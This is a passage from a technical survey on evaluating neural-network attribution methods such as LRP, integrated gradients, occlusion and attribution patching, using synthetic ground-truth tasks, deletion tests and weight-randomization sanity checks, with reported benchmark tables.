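Their remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters nearby, a user can try random values of it and see whether the output changes. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$ and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$, then $n$ queries give

$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

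With a slope of at most 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, ten queries give a sensitivity of 99.4 per cent by this formula. This works well for one feature, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features may matter only in combination. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

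## Experiments where the correct attribution is known

The correct scores for most real networks are unknown, but researchers can design tasks for which they know roughly what the scores should be. They choose which inputs determine the answer, train a network to solve the task, and check whether an attribution method scores those inputs highest.

The weakness of these experiments is that the designer knows which inputs determine the answer but not which inputs the network uses. If two sensors always carry the same signal, a network can solve the task with only one of them. A faithful method would then give the other a score of zero, which would count as a mistake in the test. A network may also use a cue that the designer overlooked.

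### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues adapted the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had used in 1996 to test the memory of recurrent networks. Each step of a sequence has two entries, and one of them is always zero. At two random steps, $a$ and $b$, the number is in the first entry. At all other steps it is in the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0 \\ n_1 & 0 & n_3 & n_4 & 0 & n_6 \end{pmatrix}$$

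The network must output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. The numbers are random and independent, so $n_a$ and $n_b$ cannot be inferred from any other step, and a network that answers correctly must use both.

Arras and colleagues used LSTMs with a single hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters. About half of the networks they trained on addition and a third of those trained on subtraction learned the task almost perfectly, and they kept 50 of these networks for each task. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps, and the 2,500 test sequences had 13 or 14.

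The table shows how closely each method's scores for the two steps correlated with the numbers at those steps, and what share of the total absolute relevance the two steps received. All figures are percentages averaged over the 50 networks. For subtraction, the correlation with $n_b$ should be −100.

| Method | Addition, $n_a$ | Addition, $n_b$ | Addition, share | Subtraction, $n_a$ | Subtraction, $n_b$ | Subtraction, share |
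|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99 |
| Gradient×input | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98 |
| CD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49 |
| Occlusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0 | 51.5 | 54 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42 |
| LRP, absolute value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 18 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 18 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15 |

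Correlation ignores scale, so the researchers also compared the sum of the two scores with the network's output. On the addition task, the mean squared difference was 0.000002 for the all-to-signal rule and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the other LRP rules.

The good results for gradient×input are surprising, because it normally counts a product of gate and signal twice. It probably did well because the gates in these small networks were almost fully open or shut, so their derivatives were close to zero and the gates got almost no score, much as under the all-to-signal rule. Gradient×input would not have this advantage in a network with half-open gates.

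### Why CD and occlusion fail on subtraction

A network can add the two numbers without tracking their order. To subtract, it has to treat a number differently depending on whether the other number came before it, and Arras and colleagues say this requires the gates.

They suggest, but did not test, that CD fails because saturated gates make its way of splitting a gate into contributions inaccurate. The way CD sorts the products may also be at fault. If $n_a$ helps set the gate that $n_b$ passes through, CD counts part of the effect of $n_b$ as an interaction and leaves it out of the score for $n_b$. Generalized CD, which lets the user count such products toward the chosen input, might then do better, but the comparison included only the original version. CD's scores also varied widely between networks that solved the task equally well. The correlation with $n_a$ had a standard deviation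 of 39 percentage points.

The researchers say occlusion fails because it produces inputs unlike the training data. Every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, and occluding either one leaves only the other. This explains only part of the failure, because three quarters of occlusion's total score went to the other steps, and removing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place.

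The trouble with occlusion may be that it replaces a step with a zero vector, whereas every step in training had one nonzero entry. In the subtraction task this entry was always between 0.5 and 1, so a network could use a positive second entry as a signal to leave its memory unchanged. If it did, occlusion measured a real dependence on steps that the designers considered irrelevant. The all-to-signal rule would miss that dependence because it gives gates no relevance, and it would score better on the test as a result.

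Arras and colleagues describe the task as a necessary but not sufficient check. Failure on a network with one hidden unit counts against a method unless the failure can be explained, but success is only weak evidence that the method will work on a network with thousands.

### Questions about generated pictures

For images, test designers usually know where the evidence is but not how much each pixel should count. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object. The main measure is the share of the total score that falls inside that object's outline. Different questions about the same picture have different targets, so a method can't do well by highlighting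 every object.

The network, which combines convolutional layers for the picture with an LSTM for the question, answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. To check that the network relied on the target object, the researchers repeated the test using only questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. Some relevance on other objects may still be legitimate, because the network has to work out which object the question refers to.

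The table gives the average share inside the outline for correctly answered questions, and for the subset whose target covered more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | All targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LRP, positive-weights rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
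| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

The researchers chose each method's settings using the known outlines, which someone explaining a real classifier would not have, so these figures show each method at its best. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 with a black baseline instead of an average colour. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommend, and LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer.

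The best LRP combination used the positive-weights rule in the hidden layers and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule for the pixels. The positive-weights rule performed better than integrated gradients, even though it fails several of the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies. This is possible because the test converts all scores to positive numbers and checks only their location, so a method could do well by putting its scores on the right object even if their signs or relative sizes were wrong.

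### Synthetic time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated series with 50 features at 50 time steps. In most of their datasets, they added 1 to the values inside a chosen box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 datasets by combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background, such as random noise or waves. They tested four architectures with ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, but not LRP or CD.

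The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature at those steps. The architecture affected the results more than the choice of method. With an LSTM, masking the highest-scoring values lowered accuracy about as fast as masking values at random. The same methods gave clearer maps when the researchers fed the whole series to a convolutional network as an image, or rearranged it as a single feature over time.

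Redundancy makes recall hard to interpret in this benchmark. In the larger boxes, more than 35 per cent of the 2,500 values, or at least 875, were informative. If the background is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the sum of three informative values gives the right class about 96 per cent of the time. A network could therefore use only a few of these values and still exceed the 95 per cent accuracy that Ismail and colleagues required. A faithful map of such a network would highlight few of the informative values, so its recall would be very low. Redundancy doesn't explain the low precision, however, since many high-scoring values carried no information about the class.

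The benchmark results also suggest that deletion tests can be misleading. The methods whose top-ranked values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed usually had the lowest precision and recall. This may be partly because the masking procedure removed values until it reached a fixed share of the total score. A method that spreads its scores over many values loses more of them at each stage, so accuracy falls faster even if many of those values are irrelevant. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also evaluates the same attributions with both deletion and known feature locations.

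Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling as a correction. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes, then does the same for each feature at the most important steps. The final score is the product of the two changes. For plain gradients on a convolutional network, this raised their combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box stayed in place and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The improvement is modest, and the method requires a new attribution map for every masked step or feature.

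*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) changed how the networks were trained instead. This improved the results of several attribution methods on the same benchmark, though they were still worst for transformers. The basic design is still in use, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) provides a Python package for building such tests.

### Subject-verb agreement in recurrent networks

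In real text, grammar can determine the correct attribution. For example, the verb in "the link provided by the editor above encourages" is singular because its subject, "link", is singular. Poerner and colleagues trained networks on Wikipedia sentences to predict from the preceding words whether a verb would be singular or plural. They then checked how often the subject received the highest attribution score. The table covers more than a million correctly predicted sentences. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the networks marked Q replace much of the recurrent calculation with convolutions.

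| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as constants | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gradient×input | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
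| Always the word before the verb | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Choosing the word just before the verb finds the subject two times out of three, so many of the sentences are easy. The length of the gradient did worse than this rule on all four networks, and gradient×input did worse on two. Replacing a word with a zero vector (occlusion) worked better than deleting it. Deletion scored 0.79 on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues suspect that deleting a word disturbs the grammar of the rest of the sentence too much.

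They also looked at about 20,000 sentences where a network predicted the wrong verb form. The likely cause of such an error is another noun with the wrong number, such as "editors" in a sentence whose subject is "link". LRP gave its highest score to a noun of the predicted number in 52 to 63 per cent of these cases, compared with 12 or 13 per cent for a random word. A method that only highlighted subjects would not pick out these nouns.

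The subject is not always the only evidence for the verb's number, though. Poerner and colleagues point out that in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already suggests a plural. A network can also have a default, as Jumelet and colleagues found with an LSTM that defaulted to singular verbs. For such a network, a faithful explanation of a singular verb might give the subject little credit, and the test would count that as an error. Poerner and colleagues accept that such problems make the absolute figures unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods are still fair.

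### Subject-verb agreement in transformers

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* repeats the test on six language models with about 28,500 harder sentences, each with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A parsing program identifies the subject. The target output is the difference between the logits of the predicted verb form and the other form. The models predicted the correct form 92 to 97 per cent of the time, and the comparison uses only the sentences where they did.

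The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The study did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
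| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient×input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit was clearly best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, while AttnLRP and the plain gradient were close on BERT-base. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changed between models with mostly similar parts. They attribute the lower figures for BERT to longer inputs produced by its tokenizer. A simpler explanation is that BERT was given the whole sentence and the other models only the words before the verb. The median input was 28 tokens for BERT, 8 for GPT-2 and 9 for Llama.

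The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, CP-LRP put 37 per cent of its positive relevance on the subject and ALTI-Logit put 34 per cent, which reverses their order. No method put more than 41 per cent there on any model. Another measure required every token outside the subject to have a score of zero or less. Gradient×input did best on this measure, at 0.50 to 0.61, but random scores would get 0.50. The researchers conclude that the measure's assumption about signs is wrong.

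Errors in the answer key can affect scores as much as the choice of method. The 2023 paper that introduced ALTI-Logit used a similar test but took the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. It reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, using a measure based on the subject's rank. The 2025 researchers corrected the subjects and found a score of 0.81. Their parser will also make some mistakes, but they don't expect these to change the ranking of the methods much.

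### How the ranking changes when order matters

The arithmetic tasks give the cleanest comparison because the architecture stays the same from addition to subtraction. Only the task and the range of the numbers change, from positive and negative to positive only. On addition, gradient×input, the all-to-signal rule, CD and occlusion perform almost equally well. On subtraction, only gradient×input and the all-to-signal rule still perform well.

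Besides the agreement test, Poerner and colleagues compared methods on documents that each joined ten sentences from different newsgroup posts. Networks classified each document's topic, and a method succeeded if its highest-scoring word came from a post on the predicted topic. Isolated words are often enough for this task. One of the methods, LIMSSE, runs the network on random snippets of up to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. The table shows the results for LSTMs.

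| Method | Topic of a mixed document | Subject of a verb |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Gradient×input | 0.59 | 0.73 |

LIMSSE fell from first place to about the level of always choosing the word before the verb, because a snippet of six words can't reveal a connection between words that are further apart. Occlusion did better on sentences than on documents, because removing one word hardly matters when a document contains many words on the same topic, but a sentence usually has only one subject. Occlusion's failure on subtraction therefore doesn't mean that it is unsuitable for all tasks that depend on order.

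The results for gradient×input depend at least as much on the network as on the task. It was nearly perfect on subtraction with one hidden unit, mediocre on agreement in larger recurrent networks, and close to random on agreement in several of the transformers. The half-each rule failed on both arithmetic tasks, yet AttnLRP, which uses it for products in attention, was the best method on both Llama models. Results from LSTMs are therefore a poor guide to which rule to use in a transformer. Neither agreement test included CD, so its failure on subtraction might not carry over to larger networks.

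## Tests that delete inputs or randomize weights

For most networks, nobody knows the correct attribution scores, so researchers test a method's scores by changing the network's inputs or weights. A deletion test removes the inputs that the method ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. A randomization test replaces the trained weights with random ones and checks whether the attribution map changes.

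### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping is the standard deletion test for images. The tester takes a finished attribution map, ranks the pixels (or small patches) by score, and replaces the highest-ranked one with a neutral value, such as black or an average colour. The network then runs again on the altered image, and the tester records the target output. The tester repeats this with the next pixel, and the next, until a chosen share of the image is gone. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the result is the average height of the curve:

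$$A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

When testers delete the highest-ranked pixels first, a lower average output means a better ranking. Suppose the output falls from 10 to 4, 3, 2 and 0 with one method's ranking, and from 10 to 9, 8, 3 and 0 with another's. The averages are 3.8 and 6, so the first method did better. Testers can also delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case a good ranking keeps the output high. Or they can start from a blank image and restore the highest-ranked pixels.

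Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores. When both smoke detectors have gone off, the alarm's output stays at 1 after we delete one detector and falls to 0 after we delete the other, whichever we delete first. Scores of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) therefore get the same result.

### Damaged inputs

Deletion also damages the input, so the output may fall only because the network performs poorly on photographs covered in black dots.

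One remedy, proposed by Sara Hooker and colleagues in 2019, is to delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. They found that several common gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

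Retraining tests a different network from the original. Suppose two smoke detectors always agree and the original network uses only the first. A faithful method ranks the first detector highest. When that detector is deleted, the retrained network learns to use the second and is as accurate as before, so the method's correct score appears wrong. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole can reveal that the image showed a bird.

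F-Fidelity, a version that takes less compute, fine-tunes the existing model on damaged inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that this shows how a model would behave if it understood such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know how the model in use behaves. They leave the model unchanged and fill the gaps with words from other examples in the dataset, excluding words that would suggest a label. This keeps the text at its original length but makes it unnatural. For example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The new words can also introduce new evidence.

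They also compare each ranking with random deletion, which damages the input by the same amount. Their test keeps the top 20 per cent of the words and measures how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In the film example, the full text scores 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, a retention of 0.79. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of words and reports the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the chosen words beat. The win rate is 92 per cent when the test removes the other words and 68 per cent when it fills the gaps.

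Tests should also keep the same amount of the input for every method, but some do not. In soft deletion tests, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80 per cent of the runs and gets a zero vector in the rest. Huang and Chan (2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this rewards high scores rather than correct ones. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while IG kept 18. Random scores ranked second of eight methods at preserving the output, scoring 0.132 against 0.089 for IG.

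Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 keep a quarter of the words on average. Taking their square roots (0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) raises that share to 45 per cent without changing the ranking. The masking in Ismail and colleagues' time-series benchmark had a similar fault.

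### How far the ranking depends on the way of deleting

The table gives percentage win rates for two ways of scoring words in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments. "Attention" is the average attention weight over all layers and heads. The inference task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Words outside the top 20 per cent | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
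| Llama 3.2 (3B), inference | Removed | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), inference | Filled in from other texts | 42.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | Removed | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | Replaced by an "unknown word" marker | 12.9 | 22.0 |

The better method changes in both cases. Basu and Chakraborty discard the marker because it makes language models of this kind produce degenerate output, but they consider the other two ways of deleting, removal and filling, legitimate. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between those two moved attention's win rate across 55 per cent, their threshold for positive evidence. Sometimes the choice hardly mattered, as in a Qwen model where attention won 77.3 per cent of the time with removal and 77.5 per cent with filling. That agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

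They also report that 18 of the 56 explanations tested by removal were worse than random, and 14 of those 18 were based on gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient highlighted the word "a" but none of the adjectives. But 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40 and 50 per cent, and the published confidence intervals for similar figures extend about five points either way, so several of these explanations may be no worse than chance.

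The wording of the prompt also affects the comparison. Across three versions of the prompt for GPT-2 on the inference task, attention ranged from 71.5 points ahead of the gradient to 2.7 points behind it. GPT-2 got only about a third of the answers right, as it would by guessing among three labels, so these results may reflect its inability to do the task more than the quality of the methods.

Huang and Chan tested methods on generated answers and biographies as well as on classification. When they controlled for how much text was kept, random scores preserved the output worst on both of their main models. Random scores did better in the opposite test, which removes high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. In that test, they beat attention on one model and gradient×input on the other, on average.

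Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models in this removal test. On one model, its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which it would have come fourth.

Deleting a word also changes the model's attention weights. When Huang and Chan held these weights at their original values during the removal test, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh out of nine on one model. Holding the weights constant could also affect results for relevance rules, but the comparison included neither LRP nor CD. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so this version of the test would probably suit it better than one that recomputes them.

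### Images

*Playing the Network Backward* compares attribution methods on an image transformer, using 565 photographs from 50 classes. The table shows scores for pixel-flipping, over the first 20 per cent of deletions, and for selectivity. Both measures delete the highest-ranked features first, and lower scores are better. The last column shows the share of relevance that falls inside the object's outline.

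| Method | Pixel-flipping | Selectivity | Share inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 | 0.52 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 6.97 | 4.85 | 0.51 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 4.58 | 0.64 |
| Alpha-beta rule adjusted to sharpen the map | 7.48 | 5.11 | 0.71 |

All the LRP variants except the sharpened one did better than SmoothGrad, which did much better than the plain gradient. AttnLRP beat the gamma rule on one deletion measure and lost to it on the other, so the evidence doesn't favour either. On two convolutional networks, LRP rules again did best at pixel-flipping, with the epsilon rule best on VGG-16 and the gamma rule best on ResNet-50.

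The sharpened map put the most relevance on the object but did worse in both deletion tests than the rule it came from. Sharpening may have removed background evidence that the network was using. The researchers chose every method's settings to put relevance on the object, which may have hurt some methods' deletion scores more than others'. When they instead chose the adjusted rule's settings for deletion, its pixel-flipping score improved to 6.78 but was still worse than AttnLRP's. The main comparison includes no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the gradient is.

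### Language models

Jantsch and colleagues tested their Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) on two tasks other than classification, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed factual statements and answered questions about a passage. They first replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, where lower is better. They then kept only the highest-ranked tokens, where higher is better. In the question-answering task, they altered only the passage. The "total" is the second result minus the first.

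| Method | Facts, deleted | Facts, kept | Facts, total | Reading, deleted | Reading, kept | Reading, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 | 22.8 | 8.6 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Gradient | 12.1 | 22.9 | 10.8 | 50.0 | 46.7 | −3.3 |
| Gradient×input | 12.6 | 21.3 | 8.7 | 34.1 | 63.2 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| Attention rollout | 13.3 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 40.6 | 69.4 | 28.9 |
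| Mean attention | 6.6 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 72.4 |
| DePass | 9.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 59.2 |
| LTP | 5.8 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 17.7 | 92.5 | 74.8 |

Gradient×input was no better than random on factual statements but clearly better on reading. Mean attention nearly matched LTP on reading and was slightly better at finding tokens whose deletion hurt the model's predictions, possibly because the answer is in the passage and the model can attend to it and copy it. On factual statements, most of LTP's lead comes from the test that keeps only the top tokens.

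LTP's designers ran this benchmark without including any version of LRP. It still offers some indirect support for AttnLRP, which should produce nearly the same scores as LTP with its default settings. Jantsch and colleagues report the same pattern on five other language models. But they always deleted tokens by setting embeddings to zero, so the benchmark does not show whether the ranking would hold with another deletion method.

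### LSTMs

In a 2019 study of recurrent networks, Arras and colleagues ran what appears to be the only deletion test that compares LRP and CD directly on an LSTM. The LSTM classified the sentiment of short film reviews. They deleted words in order of relevance and put the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion is 100. LRP with the all-to-signal rule scored 97, CD 92 and gradient×input 66.

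Occlusion is hard to match on this test because it chooses words by measuring the effect of removing each one. LRP came close with a single backward pass. The difference between 97 and 92 is too small to show much, and a few strong words often decide the sentiment of a short review. CD's failure on subtraction distinguishes the two methods far more clearly.

### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests that don't require deleting inputs. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down, and also randomized each layer separately while the others kept their trained weights. If a method is useful for debugging a network, its map should change when random weights replace the learned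 ones.

In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled a shirt. The network memorized the labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

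The results for gradient×input and IG depended on the measure. After the weights in several blocks of a photograph classifier were randomized, people could still see the bird in the maps, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Multiplying by the input explains most of this. For example, if four pixels have values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and 1, the scores are 0, 0, 15 and 5. If the random network's gradients are −1, 2, −2 and 4, the scores are 0, 0, −10 and 20. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because only those pixels can get a nonzero score, but the third pixel's score changes sign.

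*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) proposes filtering out such leftovers by comparing the maps for all classes. A pixel keeps a positive score in the chosen class's map only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with 1,000 classes, each class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score for a pixel, so about 999 in 1,000 pixels become blank.

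They applied the competition to gradient×input and LRP, and both then passed. But the competition would blank out a random network's map whether or not the trained network's map was faithful, so passing this way is weak evidence of faithfulness. The filtered scores also no longer add up to the output.

### Relevance rules that ignore later layers

Leon Sixt and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, some relevance rules converge to a map that does not depend on the later layers of a deep network. This can cause the positive-weights rule to fail the test.

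For example, suppose one neuron passes 80 per cent of its relevance to neuron A in the layer below and 20 per cent to neuron B, while its neighbour passes 40 per cent to A and 60 per cent to B. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, A gets 0.8, and if it all starts at the neighbour, A gets 0.4. The two cases differed by 1 at the start and now differ by 0.4. After another layer with the same shares, A gets 0.72 or 0.56, a difference of 0.16. After five layers the difference is 0.01, and A gets about two thirds of the relevance wherever it started. Randomizing the layers above or choosing another class would barely change the map, apart from rescaling it.

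Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Under the basic rule, the first neuron might pass on shares of 3 and −2, while its neighbour passes on −1 and 2. The difference at A then grows fourfold with every layer. This growth preserves information from the layers above, but it also produces the large scores of opposite sign that the positive-weights rule is meant to suppress.

The result matters in practice because common mixtures of LRP rules use the positive-weights rule throughout the convolutional layers. But convergence can be far from complete. In the CLEVR-XAI tests, maps from this rule usually highlighted the object that a question asked about. If the maps hadn't depended on anything above the convolutional layers, they would have been the same for every question about a picture. One likely reason for the incomplete convergence is that a convolutional layer passes relevance only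 to nearby positions, so relevance that starts on one object can't spread across the whole picture within a few layers.

### When similar maps are a failure

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a weight randomization test depends on the task. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and both could be right. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the one a random network gives. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

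Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method. Their evidence consists of example maps for these two methods and shows only that guided backpropagation can respond to training. This result doesn't make the method more informative on the ordinary photographs where its maps stayed the same. Their random network also had random weights in every layer, so a method that ignored only the later layers could still pass.

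The test results also depend on the network's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three networks that draw boxes around objects. On EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation passed as easily as IG. That network has no ReLUs, so the step that distinguishes guided backpropagation from the plain gradient never applies. On Faster R-CNN, an older network, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the measured similarity even though the maps looked wrong. The researchers scored the maps by eye on 15 images, so the differences between networks are tentative.

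Alexander Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 against using top-down randomization to rank methods. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged. If two lower neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1, and random weights of similar size connect them to the next layer, the first still contributes about 100 times as much. A faithful map of the half-random network should therefore resemble the original to some degree. The test would also give a perfect score to a method that drew a new random map every time, because its maps would never resemble each other.

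*Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the backward calculations instead of the maps. It treats relevance as travelling along random routes from the output to the input and measures how much the distributions of routes in two networks overlap. This distance jumped once the first layer was randomized, even for methods whose maps kept much of their structure. But the measure may be too sensitive, because overlap tends to multiply across layers. An overlap of 0.8 in each of 16 layers would leave about 3 per cent in total. Another problem is that users see the map, which still fails the test.

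Randomization and deletion tests can favour different methods. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule was the best LRP variant at pixel-flipping, but its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after every layer was randomized. On the image transformer, the alpha-beta rule's maps kept more of their structure after randomization than any other method's, at 0.45, but the rule easily beat the plain gradient in both deletion tests. The plain gradient passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests but came last in the deletion table for images, which shows that a map can depend on the trained weights and still rank the pixels badly.

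## Tests against interventions inside the model

Deletion tests change a network's input. Researchers can also change one activation inside the network and measure how the output changes. They can then compare this effect with the scores that an attribution method assigns to internal components, such as attention heads.

### Activation patching

Suppose a language model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. To find out which components are responsible, we also run the model on a contrasting text in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John", and store the activations. We then run the original text again, replace the output of one attention head with its stored value, and recompute the later layers.

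If the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" falls from 3 to 1, the head has an effect of −2. This procedure is called activation patching. For an original input $x$, a contrasting input $x'$ and a target output $L$, the effect of component $n$ with activation $a_n$ is

$$c_n = L\big(x \text{ with } a_n \text{ set to } a_n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Researchers usually average this over many pairs of texts. The method is slow because each component needs its own forward pass. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. Patching each one separately at every position of a 15-word text takes more than 2,000 runs, and patching single neurons takes far more.

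### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the target output at the original input:

$$\hat c_n = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n}\right|_{x}$$

This takes one forward pass for each text and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. It is gradient×input with the contrasting activation as the baseline, so it has the same problem with saturation. In the alarm example, $\min(1, s)$, changing $s$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 2 is zero. Changing $s$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2 because the gradient at 0 is 1.

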